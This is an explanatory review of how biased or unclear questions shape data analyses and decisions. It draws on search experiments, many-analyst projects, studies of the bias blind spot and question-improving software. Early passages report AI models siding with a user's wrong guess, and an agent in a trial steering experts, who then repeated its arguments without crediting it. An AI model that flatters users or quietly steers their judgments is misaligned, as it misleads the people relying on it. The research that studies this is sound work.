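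This helps explain why a mild guess did much more damage here than a stated expectation did in Bertran and colleagues' experiment. Their agents had the whole dataset from the start, so an expectation could affect only the analysis. Xiao and Yu's agents had to choose which evidence to fetch, and the guess suggested where to look.

Haiku 4.5, GLM-5 and MiniMax M2.5 usually opened the opposing evidence but sometimes still sided with the user, in up to 45% of these cases for MiniMax. Telling the models to search for evidence against the leading answer raised GLM-5's accuracy by 30.1 points but lowered MiniMax's by 10.5, even though MiniMax opened more opposing documents. Users therefore can't assume that a system has weighed both sides well just because it has looked at them.

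Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 resisted the wrong guess, but the order of search results affected their answers. In a separate test that limited the models to three searches or document openings, Xiao and Yu swapped two documents so that the one supporting the wrong answer came first. Opus 5 then gave the wrong answer 26 percentage points more often, and Sonnet 5 did so 15 points more often. Order made almost no difference when the models received the full text of all the evidence at once.

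These results also complicate Allen and Peterson's link between capability and sycophancy. The newer Claude models were less affected by the guess than Haiku 4.5, while the GPT-5.6 models were the most affected. The tasks also differ, since a user who says "can you check?" invites disagreement, unlike one who says "I want to show."

### When analysts adopt the system's preference

AI systems also influence their users. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that the agent writes the code while the expert decides what to measure and how to interpret the evidence. In *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, the research paper it summarises, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this assumption with 50 professionals experienced in estimating causes and effects. The professionals used Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.8 to analyse data from a fictional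 farming cooperative, and recommended whether to expand or end an advisory programme for farms.

The analysis involved four choices with two defensible options each: how to measure the outcome, which comparison method to use, which farms the estimate should cover, and how to weight them. Unknown to the participants, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour. The agent argued honestly for its option, and its hidden instructions told it to change its position if the data clearly contradicted that option.

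Participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the agent had no influence. For the outcome measure alone, Zhang and Coston report that 92% followed the agent. Participants who had already taken a side were 53 percentage points more likely to change it if the agent disagreed than if it agreed.

The agent's preference about the final recommendation had a smaller effect, 17 points, which could be due to chance (p = 0.069). But the four earlier choices determined what the data appeared to show. The researchers could predict 82% of the recommendations just from the options the agent had favoured on those choices, compared with 61% if they had always guessed the more common recommendation. They did not plan this analysis in advance. Cornelißen (2026) adds in *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* that the researchers registered the main plan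 only after the first 17 participants had started.

Both options were defensible, so following the agent was not in itself a mistake. The participants' explanations are more worrying. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. The trial can't show whether they found the arguments convincing or simply went along with them.

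The agent also seems to have prevented errors. According to 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial, 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws, compared with 6% of those done with it. The report leaves out how the researchers chose the people who worked without AI, so differences between the groups could explain some of this gap. According to the report, neither experience nor self-rated expertise reliably reduced the agent's influence, although 50 people are too few to rule out a moderate effect.

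None of the participants was a non-expert analyst. People without training might follow the agent even more often, because they would have fewer reasons to object, but they might also benefit more from its advice. In ordinary use, the system's preference is not randomized, so if ten branches of a company ask the same model how to measure customer loyalty, they may all receive the same suggestion. A manager could then mistake their agreement for independent confirmation.

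## How often a biased question changes the conclusion

Experiments on people and AI systems show that a biased question can change an answer, but they provide little evidence of how often this happens. Researchers usually give everyone in a group the same biased question. In an office, only some questions are biased, some of those still lead to the right answer, and some wrong answers don't change what anyone does.

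### Three numbers to multiply

The share of decisions that change because of biased questions is the product of three numbers: the share of questions that are biased, the chance that a biased question gives a different answer from a neutral one, and the chance that the different answer changes the decision.

Suppose a company's managers ask 400 questions of its data in a year, each to inform one decision. Suppose also that 100 of the questions are biased, that 40 of those get a materially different answer than a neutral version would, and that 10 of those 40 answers lead to a different decision. Biased questions then change 10 of the 400 decisions, or 2.5%.

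The multiplication works only if all three figures describe the same people asking the same kinds of questions. For example, managers may take more care over questions about expensive decisions, and then most of the biased questions will be about decisions that matter little.

The figures also depend on the type of bias. An analyst who asks for the bank's largest loans instead of its late payers will almost certainly get a different list, but the decision changes only if staff are free to choose which files to open. A framing effect leaves the number unchanged, so there is no different answer to count, but the wording directly affects the decision. In the disease problem, the share of people who choose the certain option usually differs by about 25 percentage points between opposite wordings. An average over all types of bias would hide these differences.

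### The caffeine studies as an example

Leung and Urminsky's experiments provide figures for the whole chain on one topic, caffeine. About 25% of the search terms people wrote leaned one way, and Dutch students were 16 percentage points more likely to choose a caffeinated drink after searching for caffeine's benefits than after searching for its risks. The 16-point gap combines the last two numbers in the chain because it measures how much the search changed the choice, regardless of how it affected each student's beliefs.

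If 100 people each wrote a search term and then chose a drink, about 25 of them would write a term that leans one way. If all 25 searched for benefits instead of risks, about 4 more of them (16% of 25) would choose the caffeinated drink. The wording of the other 75 terms has no effect, so the share of all 100 people choosing that drink would shift by at most about 4 percentage points.

The true shift is probably smaller than 16 points, because that is the difference between two opposite searches. A fair comparison would be with a neutral search, which Leung and Urminsky included in a different caffeine experiment that measured beliefs but not choices.

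| Search that participants had to use | Average belief about caffeine afterwards (higher is more positive) | Distance from the balanced search |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits | 5.06 | 0.63 above |
| Benefits and risks | 4.43 | None |
| Risks | 3.51 | 0.92 below |

Each one-sided search moved beliefs only about half the distance between the two extremes (41% for benefits and 59% for risks). If drink choices followed the same pattern, a one-sided search would shift them by 6.5 to 9.5 points compared with a neutral search. Across all 100 people, about 2 choices would change.

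This estimate combines figures from two different samples. The 25% comes from 768 online participants with an average age of 37, and the 16 points come from 346 students with an average age of 21. The 16-point figure is also imprecise. If the students were split about evenly between the two groups, the true gap could plausibly be between 6 and 26 points, which would mean a ceiling of 1.5 to 6.5 points.

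Leung and Urminsky also assigned the students' searches at random to isolate the effect of the search, so many students must have searched for the opposite of what they believed. Outside the laboratory, someone who types "caffeine health risks" is more likely to already suspect that caffeine is harmful, and may have avoided the caffeinated drink anyway. The main harm to that person is failing to change their mind when they should, which is harder to observe than a switch between drinks.

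The 25% counts only terms with one-sided wording, but a neutral term can still bring back one-sided results. Leung and Urminsky found that the most common caffeine searches on Google produced more one-sided results, mostly negative, than a balanced search did. In an experiment with their own search engine, participants who saw results for terms they had written themselves and those who saw results about the risks ended up among the most negative about caffeine. The 4-point ceiling therefore applies only to one-sided wording, and the total effect of poorly chosen search terms could be larger.

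### Counting biased questions outside the laboratory

The 25% comes from people who wrote a search term because a researcher asked them to. To see whether ordinary users search similarly, Leung and Urminsky collected the 73 caffeine-related terms that people typed into Google at least 1,000 times a month. Raters judged that 26% of these leaned one way, nearly the same as in the experiment.

The match is encouraging, but the two percentages measure different things. The 26% counts each of the 73 terms once, however often people search for it, so if the most popular terms are neutral, the share of actual searches that lean could be well below 26%. The 25% includes terms with only a slight tilt, because the experiments counted a term as leaning if its rating differed at all from the midpoint of the scale. Caffeine may also not be typical, since the average share of leaning terms across the six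 topics in that experiment was 19%.

Leung and Urminsky also looked at Google searches between the American presidential election of November 2020 and the inauguration. In states where more people had voted Republican, users were more likely to search for "Trump win" or "Trump won" than for the same phrases about Biden (a correlation of 0.53). The correlation is evidence that real searches follow beliefs, but it doesn't measure what share of searches were one-sided, and a voter who typed "Trump won" may have been checking a rumour.

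Records of questions put to databases would be closer to an analyst's work, but researchers have mostly examined them for ambiguity. Gomm and colleagues cite studies of working systems that found a large share of ambiguous questions. They also analyzed 15 collections of questions that researchers use to test such systems and found that only a small fraction of the questions had a single possible reading. Many of the questions contained details that an ordinary user would not know, such as an exact column name or an order number, because people had written them while looking at the tables, so the collections are a poor guide to what managers ask.

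Ambiguity is also a different problem from bias. A request for "clients with the largest loans" is fairly clear, but it misleads a bank that is looking for risky accounts. The same request would be sensible if the bank wanted to invite its biggest borrowers to a dinner. A log of database questions would not be enough to tell ambiguity from bias, because it rarely records the decision behind each question.

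Surveys of executives can cover decisions, but they record opinions about how often organisations misdiagnose problems. Executives can remember only the wrong questions that somebody eventually noticed. Kimball described this difficulty in 1957, when he wrote that only the corrected cases come to light. Executives may also blame a failed project on a badly chosen question and overlook poor execution or bad luck.

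Leung and Urminsky counted real search terms but did not find out what the searchers went on to do. Nutt followed real decisions for two years but sorted them by how managers had developed their options, without recording what they asked of data. Neither project therefore measured how often a biased question changes a real decision, and multiplying figures from separate experiments is a substitute for that measurement.

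A company could measure how often biased questions change its own decisions. It would take a random sample of requests, record the decision each one informs, and have two people judge whether the question is biased before anyone sees a result. An analyst would then run each biased question alongside a neutral version and show the decision maker one of the two answers, chosen at random. The sample would have to be large, because if 10 of 400 decisions changed, the true share could still be anywhere from about 1% to 5%.

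### Many researchers, one question

Several large projects have given many research teams the same data and the same question, so they measure how much conclusions vary when the question stays the same. That variation is a useful baseline for judging the effect of a biased question. If competent analysts often disagree about an identical question, a manager who gets conflicting answers to a biased question and a neutral one can't assume that the bias caused the conflict.

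Silberzahn and colleagues (2018) asked 29 teams whether football referees were more likely to give red cards to players with dark skin than to players with light skin. According to Bertran and colleagues, 20 teams found significant evidence that they were, and 9 did not. The teams' estimates were less divided than this count suggests. The median estimate was that the odds of a red card were 31% higher for players with very dark skin than for players with very light skin. Because red cards are rare, this means roughly five in 1,000 games instead of four. Most teams' estimates were close to the median, but the full range was from slightly lower odds to nearly three times the odds. Some teams with similar estimates disagreed about significance because they calculated the uncertainty differently.

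*Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis* (Breznau, Rinke and colleagues, 2022) describes a second project, in which 73 teams tested whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. The estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive, although most were near zero. All the teams had first reproduced an earlier study that found no effect, which may have pulled their later estimates towards zero.

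Before the analysis, the organisers asked the researchers whether immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, used the answers to compare 71 of the teams. The average estimate was 0.014 for pro-immigration teams and −0.019 for anti-immigration teams, where a negative number means that immigration reduces support for social policies. Borjas and Breznau call this raw difference of 0.033 small, but it grew to 0.085 after they adjusted for the teams' academic disciplines, skills and experience. A difference of 0.085 is enough to move a team from the 16th percentile of estimates to the 63rd. Five decisions about the design of the analysis accounted for about two-thirds of the gap.

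Researchers dispute whether the gap is real. In their 2026 comment *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings*, Auspurg and Brüderl reproduced the numbers but argued that they depend on a coding error. The adjusted analysis compares teams with similar mixes of disciplines, so it drops any team that is alone in its category. According to Auspurg and Brüderl, this removed 80 estimates by four teams whose results contradicted the theory, and the effect is no longer statistically significant when those estimates are included. *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, a blog post about the comment, reports that 81 of Auspurg and Brüderl's 84 alternative models showed no significant effect of ideology.

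In *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, Borjas and Breznau (2026) deny that there was a coding error and see no need for a correction. They add that their original paper already acknowledged its small sample.

Auspurg and Brüderl make the stronger case about how much the result can support, because an effect that is small in the raw data and large only after one particular adjustment is convincing only if there is a good reason for that adjustment. But the lack of a significant effect does not prove that researchers' views made no difference. Few teams opposed immigration, so even a moderate difference would have been hard to detect. The dispute also affects the human benchmark that Miao and colleagues used for their AI agents, but not the gap they found between agents with opposing beliefs.

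The organisers of such projects may have picked topics on which researchers were likely to disagree. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* avoids this problem by sampling 100 published studies from many fields. Of the individual reanalyses, 74% reached the original conclusion. More than half of the reanalysts agreed with that conclusion for 80 of the 100 claims, but all of them agreed for only 34.

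If each of five reanalysts had an independent 74% chance of agreeing with the original, all five would agree with it on about 22% of claims. The actual share was higher because some claims hold up better than others. Nearly half of the claims from experiments held up in every reanalysis, compared with less than a third of those from observational data, such as surveys and administrative records. Business data are mostly observational, so a company's conclusions may be among those less likely to hold up.

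The 26% of reanalyses that failed to confirm the original conclusion give a rough baseline for how often analysts disagree about a fixed question. This rate is probably higher than it would be for two ordinary analysts, because every original study had reported an effect and published effects tend to be exaggerated. The average effect (Cohen's d) was 0.73 in the original studies and 0.49 in the reanalyses. The researchers dropped studies whose claims were too ambiguous to match with a single statistical result, so they couldn't test how much disagreement comes from unclear questions.

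### When the question is unclear

The sociologists Katrin Auspurg and Josef Brüderl argued in 2021 that an unclear question caused much of the spread in the red card project's results. They read the 29 teams' reports and found at least four interpretations of the question of whether dark-skinned players were "more likely" to receive red cards.

1. Some teams took the question literally and compared how often the two groups received red cards.
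2. Most teams looked for discrimination, meaning that referees treat players differently only because of their skin tone. To answer this, an analyst has to allow for other differences between players, such as their position on the field.
3. Some teams looked for whatever best explained red cards and checked whether skin tone was part of it.
4. Others tried unusual methods in the hope of finding something new, partly because they knew that many other teams were working on the same data.

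Auspurg and Brüderl then took the discrimination question alone and ran 486 versions of the analysis, covering every combination of the choices they considered reasonable. The median estimate was 28% higher odds, close to the 31% of the original teams, but the spread was much smaller. The standard deviation of the odds ratios was 0.06, compared with 0.45 for the teams. (An odds ratio of 1.28 means 28% higher odds.)

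A computer working through a list of choices drawn up by two people will naturally produce more agreement than 29 independent teams, who made mistakes and had ideas that were not on the list. A better test is to look only at the ten teams that had clearly tried to measure discrimination. The standard deviation of their estimates was 0.10, which supports the argument, although ten teams are few and the original figure of 0.45 includes two extreme estimates.

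Auspurg and Brüderl also warned that analyses can agree because the question is clear and still be wrong. They calculated that a factor missing from the data, such as the exact number of minutes each player spent on the field, could explain the result even if its influence were modest. They thought it fairly likely that the effect would vanish with better data.

Huntington-Klein, Pörtner and colleagues (2025), in *The Sources of Researcher Variation in Economics*, tested the argument with human teams. They asked 146 teams to estimate how DACA affected the chance that eligible people worked full-time. DACA is an American programme that lets some immigrants who arrived as children work legally. Every team did the task three times, with less freedom each time. The table shows the range of the middle half of the teams' estimates and of their sample sizes.

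| What the organisers had fixed | Range of estimates | Range of sample sizes |
|---|---|---|
| The effect to estimate and the source of the data | 3.1 percentage points | 295,187 |
| Also the people to compare | 4.0 percentage points | 29,144 |
| Also the cleaning of the data | 2.4 percentage points | About 0 |

Specifying whom to compare made the sample sizes much more similar, but the estimates moved slightly further apart. Huntington-Klein and colleagues attribute this largely to teams that did not follow the instructions closely. The teams agreed most when they also received data that the organisers had cleaned, but this improvement was not statistically significant.

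The result weakens the vague-question argument less than it seems to, because the organisers made a question that was already fairly clear more precise. The teams knew from the start that they had to estimate the effect of one programme on one outcome for the people it covered, so they had fewer ways to misread the task than the teams in the red card project. A precise question also doesn't seem to guarantee agreement, since Bertran and colleagues' AI agents disagreed even when they all had to estimate the same precisely defined quantity.

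Unclear wording matters most when a question has two readings with different answers. *Matched Starts, Divergent Objects* (2026) describes a distinction by Kummerfeld and Jones between an overarching question and the formal questions into which analysts translate it. In the Berkeley admissions data, women had a lower admission rate than men across the six departments taken together, but for the most part departments did not favour men over women who applied to the same department. Someone who asks "Were women at a disadvantage?" could mean overall or within departments, and the conclusion depends on which reading the analyst picks.

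An ordinary business question such as "Do older customers complain more?" can be read in two ways. A manager deciding how many people should answer the phones needs the plain complaint rates, while one who suspects that older customers find the website confusing needs to compare customers who bought the same products. Neither reading is biased, but answering the wrong one can change the decision as much as a biased question would.

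### From the laboratory to the office

The experiments probably make biased questions look more harmful than they usually are. Researchers compare opposite questions and choose topics on which people can change their minds. Leung and Urminsky chose caffeine partly because people tend to have flexible opinions about it. Their students also chose a drink soon after a single search, with little at stake. A manager deciding whether to close a shop will normally hear from colleagues, see other figures and have weeks to think. Budgets, contracts and laws may also leave only one realistic option, whatever the data show.

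Other differences suggest the opposite. People's search terms reflected their beliefs more closely when they chose the food or drink themselves than when Leung and Urminsky set the topic. Managers usually ask about their own projects and may have more reason to hope for a particular answer.

The search experiments also cover only the direction of the wording, not questions that measure the wrong thing, omit the cases that matter or ignore a better option. These mistakes may be more or less common than slanted wording, but they can change an answer much more. In the loan example, someone who asks for the largest loans finds 4 defaults instead of 50.

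If each question has a 2% chance of changing a decision, a manager who asks 50 unrelated questions a year has about a 64% chance that at least one decision will change. A single biased question can also affect many decisions when an organisation builds it into a dashboard or software, even though it would be counted only once. For example, the developers of the health-cost algorithm in effect asked once which patients would cost the most, and hospitals then used the answer for patient after patient.

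Counting changed decisions also gives them all equal weight, although two hospitals in 100 choosing the wrong patients for extra care is far more serious than two students in 100 choosing a different energy drink. Some changed decisions are improvements, because a one-sided search can lead someone to a true fact they would otherwise have missed. An organisation deciding how much effort to spend checking its questions has to multiply the chance of a changed decision by the harm a wrong decision would do, and for most questions only the people making the decision can estimate that harm.

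## Whether people notice and correct biased questions

A bank analyst who asks for the largest loans can still avoid a bad decision by noticing that the question is biased before staff open any files. Experiments suggest that people seldom notice such mistakes on their own, mainly because a biased judgement doesn't feel biased to the person making it. Help works better, particularly when it doesn't depend on people first suspecting their own judgement.

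### Seeing bias in others

Most people think they are less biased than others, a tendency psychologists call the bias blind spot. Pronin, Lin and Ross (2002), in *The Bias Blind Spot*, gave 24 Stanford students neutral descriptions of eight biases, such as taking credit for success while blaming failure on circumstances. The students rated how strongly they and the average American showed each one, on a scale from 1 to 9. Their mean rating was 5.31 for themselves and 6.75 for the average American. Stanford students may have some reason to think they judge better than the average American, so another 30 compared themselves with their classmates. They also rated themselves as less biased, but the gap was smaller (5.05 and 5.85).

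Those 30 students were more modest about putting things off, fearing public speaking and underestimating how long a task will take. They rated themselves slightly worse than their classmates (5.68 versus 5.05), although the difference could be due to chance. People find out about such failings when a deadline passes or their hands shake. Similarly, in a survey on 16 biases, 76 travellers at San Francisco airport claimed to be less prone than other travellers to the biases that are hard to notice in oneself, but not to the others. The hard-to-notice biases were mostly the more embarrassing ones too, so vanity may explain part of the result.

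A biased question is usually hard to notice in this sense, because its answer looks normal.

People often deny a bias just after showing it. In another of Pronin and colleagues' experiments, 79 of 91 students rated themselves better than the average Stanford student on traits such as dependability and selfishness. They then read that 70 to 80% of people do this, and were asked how their ratings would compare with the most accurate measures available. Only 19 of the 79 (24%) said they had flattered themselves. Most of the others stood by their ratings, and 13% thought they had been too modest. Some of them were right, since about half of any group is above the middle. But if the 91 were typical Stanford students, at least 33 of the 79 had overrated themselves, so at least 14 of the 60 who denied it were wrong.

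A colleague may be better placed to spot a biased question than the person asking it. Pronin and colleagues gave 20 pairs of students a fake test of social intelligence and told one student in each pair, chosen at random, that they had done well and the other that they had done badly. In 15 pairs, the student with the good score considered the test more valid. The students in those pairs thought the score had influenced their partner's opinion of the test (4.30 on a scale from 1 to 7) more than their own (3.57). However, Pronin and colleagues also think people are too quick to see bias in anyone who disagrees with them, so a colleague's objection may be mistaken.

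### Whether ability or expertise protects

In *Bias Blind Spot*, Scopelliti, Morewedge and colleagues (2015) turned these ratings into a scale covering 14 biases. A person's score is the rating they give the average American minus the rating they give themselves, averaged over the 14 biases. Ratings ran from 1 to 7, and the average score among 661 American online workers was 1.48. About 85% scored reliably above zero by a fairly lenient test, and only one person scored reliably below it.

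Scopelliti and colleagues found little sign that people with high scores make better decisions, which they should do if they are right about themselves.

| Measure | People | Correlation with blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Resisting framing effects | 100 | 0.14 (could be chance) |
| Average of six tests of decision-making skill | 100 | 0.08 (could be chance) |
| Twelve puzzles with a tempting wrong answer | 101 | −0.23 |
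| Mathematics score on the SAT, a US college admission test | 248 | −0.13 |
| Enjoying hard thinking | 260 | 0.16 |

The puzzles are like the one about the bat and the ball. People who thought themselves less biased than others did slightly worse on them and on the mathematics test. Those who enjoy hard thinking had slightly larger blind spots, while people with more education had smaller ones. All these relationships are weak, and with only 100 people, the tests of decision-making skill could have missed a weak relationship. Scopelliti and colleagues also cite 2008 work by the psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West, which found little or no relation between recognising a particular bias in oneself and committing it.

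Professional experience offers little more protection. World Bank staff showed the framing effect, and experienced mechanics underestimated how much a fault tree had left out.

The blind spot can also make people less willing to listen. Scopelliti and colleagues asked 178 people to estimate the weight of 30 household objects from pictures. After each estimate, participants saw someone else's and could revise their own. People with small blind spots moved 22% of the way towards the other estimate, and people with large ones moved 16%. The difference is modest, and both groups mostly kept to their own guess. An analyst may well also keep to their choice of loan size when a colleague questions it.

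### When people see both versions of a question

In *Deep Thoughts and Shallow Frames*, LeBoeuf and Shafir (2003) tested whether more careful thought reduces framing effects, using seven problems and 365 Princeton students. Each student saw one version of a problem, and half of the students had to explain their choices. The students also completed a questionnaire about how much they enjoy thinking. The table shows three of the problems.

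| Choice | First wording | Second wording |
|---|---|---|
| Gamble in the disease problem | 28% (lives saved) | 68% (deaths) |
| Even chance of $300 or $500 rather than a certain $400 | 28% (as gains) | 57% (as losses) |
| Radiation rather than surgery for cancer | 27% (survival rates) | 51% (death rates) |

All seven problems produced framing effects. Having participants explain their choices did not reduce the effects, and people who enjoy thinking were about as susceptible as everyone else. Earlier researchers had reported that explanations help, but their results were mixed. In one of the experiments that found a benefit, participants had to spend 50 minutes on a problem before choosing.

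In a second study, LeBoeuf and Shafir gave people both versions of each problem. Those who enjoy thinking were no better at resisting the framing of the first version they saw, but their answers were more consistent across the two. They could apply the principle that equivalent descriptions deserve the same answer once they had seen both versions, because the first alone gave them nothing to compare.

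So a manager who reads that the company lost 100 customers would probably gain more from seeing that it kept 900 than from thinking longer about the 100. Seeing both doesn't guarantee a better decision, because someone who notices that two questions are equivalent may just repeat their first answer. Their answers are then consistent but still depend on which version came first. Comparing versions also works only for wordings that have an equivalent, so it can't correct a question that measures the wrong thing.

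### Searching a second time

An analyst who doubts an answer will often ask another question. In their Study 6, Leung and Urminsky tested whether this helps. They asked 130 people to rate their beliefs about caffeine, search Google with a term of their own and rate their beliefs again. Half also had to do a second search before giving their final rating.

The correlation between participants' first and final beliefs was 0.73 after two searches and 0.58 after one. If the second search had broadened their views, the correlation would have been lower after two searches. The difference could be due to chance, and a study of this size can't rule out a small benefit from searching again. Leung and Urminsky conclude that people don't spontaneously correct for their narrow searches. Participants may also have had good reasons for their original beliefs, in which case keeping them was not a mistake.

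Follow-up questions to a database have the same weakness if they keep the original assumption. For example, an analyst who assumes that large loans are risky might ask for the largest loans, then for the largest loans by region. Neither query tests that assumption.

People can sometimes tell that an answer is one-sided when asked to judge it. In *Can Users Detect Biases or Factual Errors in Generated Responses*, Łajewska, Balog and colleagues (2024) wrote chatbot-style answers and had online workers rate them. In one study, some answers contained factual errors or had missing or invalid sources. The workers did not recognise the errors, and a missing source did not lower their confidence. In the other, some answers covered only one viewpoint or gave one far more space than the rest, such as an account of President Nixon's legacy that dwelt on the Watergate scandal. Workers recognised these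 problems more easily.

The second result is encouraging, but the workers had to rate the balance of every answer, so they knew what to look for. Łajewska and colleagues also made the flaws easy to detect and expect them to be much harder to spot in real conversations. Leung and Urminsky asked people only how useful and relevant their search results were, without telling them that the results might be lopsided. People rated results from their own search terms about the same as broader results.

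### Imagining the opposite search

A prompt before searching can help people account for the bias in a one-sided search term. In Study 7, Leung and Urminsky randomly assigned 431 people to search for either the benefits or the risks of caffeine. Before searching, half had to consider how their beliefs might differ if they used the opposite term. The others got the same question only after searching and rating their beliefs.

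| When people considered the opposite term | Belief after searching for benefits | Belief after searching for risks | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| After rating their beliefs | 5.16 | 3.49 | 1.67 |
| Before searching | 4.76 | 3.89 | 0.87 |

The prompt cut the gap roughly in half, moving each group 0.40 points towards the other. An arbitrary choice of search term still made a clear difference. The hint in Enke's experiment on hidden numbers also helped many people, but not everyone.

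The participants did not have to notice the bias themselves, because the researchers already knew which way the terms leaned and what the opposite was. A search engine could easily detect words such as "benefits" and "risks", but many business questions have no clear opposite. The opposite of the largest loans is presumably the smallest loans. Comparing the two would show the analyst that large loans default less often, but not that missed payments are a much better warning sign.

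### Broader results for the same question

Search engines can also change the results they return without changing the question. In Study 8a, Leung and Urminsky had 333 people type a caffeine search into a custom search engine, which showed each person results for their own term, for caffeine's benefits, for its risks, or for both benefits and risks. People who saw results for both held beliefs between those of the benefits and risks groups. They rated the results about as useful and relevant as did people who saw results for their own term.

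Three more experiments compared people's own results with broader ones. In two of them, the question was how age affects thinking ability, and the researchers introduced it through a debate about whether younger or older people make better leaders. The effect sizes in the table were calculated from the printed test statistics, assuming groups of equal size.

| Experiment | People | Belief with ordinary results | Belief with broader results | Cohen's d |
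|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age and thinking, search engine (Study 8b) | 770 | 3.28 | 3.88 | 0.42 |
| Caffeine, search engine (Study 9a) | 193 | 4.22 | 4.72 | 0.30 |
| Age and thinking, chatbot (Study 9b) | 793 | 3.40 | 3.98 | 0.39 |

In Study 9a, the search engine alternated between the top results for the person's own term and results about both risks and benefits, so people still got what they asked for. In Study 9b, a chatbot built on ChatGPT answered each person's own query. One version had instructions to give the most relevant and accurate answer, and the other a balanced view with pros and cons. Both had a limit of about 250 words, so the balanced version did not offer more to read. In all three experiments, people rated the broader results about as useful and relevant as the ordinary ones.

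These effects are small to moderate, and they don't show that beliefs became more accurate, because Leung and Urminsky did not compare people's beliefs with the scientific evidence on caffeine or ageing. In each case, the broader results made the average person more positive, probably because ordinary results on these topics lean towards the negative. A system that always presents two sides could make a weak case look as good as a strong one. Leung and Urminsky acknowledge that broader results could expose some users to more misinformation and may only confuse someone who wants a specific fact, such as the Eiffel Tower's opening hours.

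Microsoft tried something similar. After it added a language model to its Bing search engine, the system sometimes rewrote a user's query before searching. Leung and Urminsky found that it changed "nuclear energy is good" to "nuclear energy pros and cons". It didn't do this consistently, and in an experiment with 296 people, the caffeine searches still made people's beliefs diverge.

An optional tool might do less than the broader results in the experiments, which reached everyone, including people who saw no need for them. In a separate survey of 101 people, 84% said they would be interested in a "Search Broadly" button. But people who think their question is fine have little reason to press it, and in the four studies where Leung and Urminsky asked people why they had chosen their search terms, no more than 11% said they were looking for confirmation.

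### Training

Training people to ask less biased questions could help them with every dashboard and search engine they use. Scopelliti and colleagues tested a very short version of such training on 297 people. Half read an article about the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to explain someone's behaviour by their personality when almost anyone would have acted the same way in their situation. An analyst might make this error by asking which branch managers are the worst, without considering that some branches are in poor locations. The article described the error, gave examples and explained how to avoid it. The others read an unrelated article about trust.

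Everyone then answered nine questions designed to reveal the error. Judging by the reported coefficients, the training article reduced errors by about 30%. It had no reliable effect on people whose blind-spot score was above 2.55, well above the average in the larger sample. Scopelliti and colleagues conclude that people who think they are unbiased resist training.

The study's figures support another possible explanation, that people with a large blind spot gained less from the training because they were already making fewer errors. Among people who read the unrelated article, each extra point of blind spot went with about 14% fewer errors. Among those who read the training article, the blind spot made almost no difference to the number of errors. For this one bias, people who thought they were less biased than others seem to have been partly right.

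The test came straight after the article, so it doesn't measure how long the benefit lasts. In *Debiasing Decisions*, Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015) found that a single session with a training game or video still reduced several biases at least two months later. Scopelliti and colleagues report that feedback and training in a related project also reduced people's bias blind spot by as much as 39%.

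Improvement on test questions doesn't prove that people will judge better at work, where nobody reminds them of the lesson. The trial by Sellier and colleagues with business students in Paris is better evidence that the lesson carries over, because the students solved the racing case outside the training. Trained students were less likely than untrained ones to choose to race, but the case didn't require them to ask for missing data.

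### Software that suggests better questions

VeriMinder, the system by Mohole and Galhotra that was the source of the loan example, is designed to improve the question itself. The user types a question and describes the decision it should inform. VeriMinder runs the original query, checks the question for weaknesses and suggests alternatives. After the user picks some of these, it shows the old and new results side by side, with an explanation of what was wrong with the original question.

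A language model looks for weaknesses in four ways. It checks the question against the list of 53 biases, and it checks whether the data suit the question, for example whether values are missing or a total should be a rate. It then looks for gaps in the reasoning, using the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's model of argument. In the loan example, the claim is that certain clients are risky, the evidence is that their loans are large, and the assumption linking them is that large loans default more often. Finally, it raises objections, such as that this may be the wrong question for the problem.

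The system generates candidate suggestions from twelve prompt templates, each taking a different approach to the problem. Two of three AI critics, picked at random, evaluate each candidate, and the system then revises the candidates once.

Describing the decision may be one of the most useful steps, because software can't judge a question without knowing what it is for.

Singh and Sharma (2026), in *From Question-First to Analyst-First*, describe a commercial system that proposes questions before the user has asked any. It explores a company's data in advance and uses packaged expertise, such as what a chartered accountant would want to review, to write reports and suggest about thirty questions. It also recalculates every published number with a separate query and suppresses any that differ by more than 1%. Singh and Sharma say this check can't establish whether a measure is the right one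 for the business, and they have not tested the system on users.

### How VeriMinder defines a good question

Mohole and Galhotra base their definition on an idea from the physicist David Deutsch, that a good explanation is hard to vary because changing any part of it would spoil it. The loan question is easy to vary. "Clients with the oldest loans" would sound about as plausible, which suggests that nothing ties loan size to the decision. They express the idea as a "hard-to-vary" score:

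HV(S) = I(T; S) / DL(S)

T is the outcome that matters for the decision, and S is the set of facts the question uses. I(T; S) is their mutual information, which measures how much knowing S reduces uncertainty about T. DL(S) is the length of the description, which Mohole and Galhotra set equal to the number of facts in S when they tested the score. A high score means that a question gives a lot of information about the outcome relative to its complexity.

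Uncertainty is measured in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. If a share p of loans default, the uncertainty about any one loan is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). In the earlier example, 85 of 1,000 loans default, so the uncertainty is 0.420 bits. Half of the 100 loans with a missed payment default, so the uncertainty about each of them is one bit, while for each of the other 900 it is 0.237 bits. The average is 0.313 bits, so knowing which loans had a missed payment removes 0.106 bits. The last row of the table adds an invented fact, a recent job loss, that removes another 0.050 bits.

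| Facts used by the question | Information about default | Number of facts | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the loan is among the 100 largest | 0.0025 bits | 1 | 0.0025 |
| Whether the client has missed a payment | 0.106 bits | 1 | 0.106 |
| Missed payment and recent job loss | 0.156 bits | 2 | 0.078 |

The score separates the first two questions clearly. Missed payments give the bank about 42 times as much information about default as loan size does. But the last row shows a drawback of counting facts. Adding job losses lowers the score even though it helps the bank find risky loans more effectively, because a new fact raises the score only if it adds more information than the existing facts provide on average. Used strictly, the formula would usually favour questions about a single fact.

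The score also depends on choosing the right outcome. If a hospital used future medical costs as T, past costs would probably score very well, and nobody could tell from the formula that the hospital should have been predicting illness.

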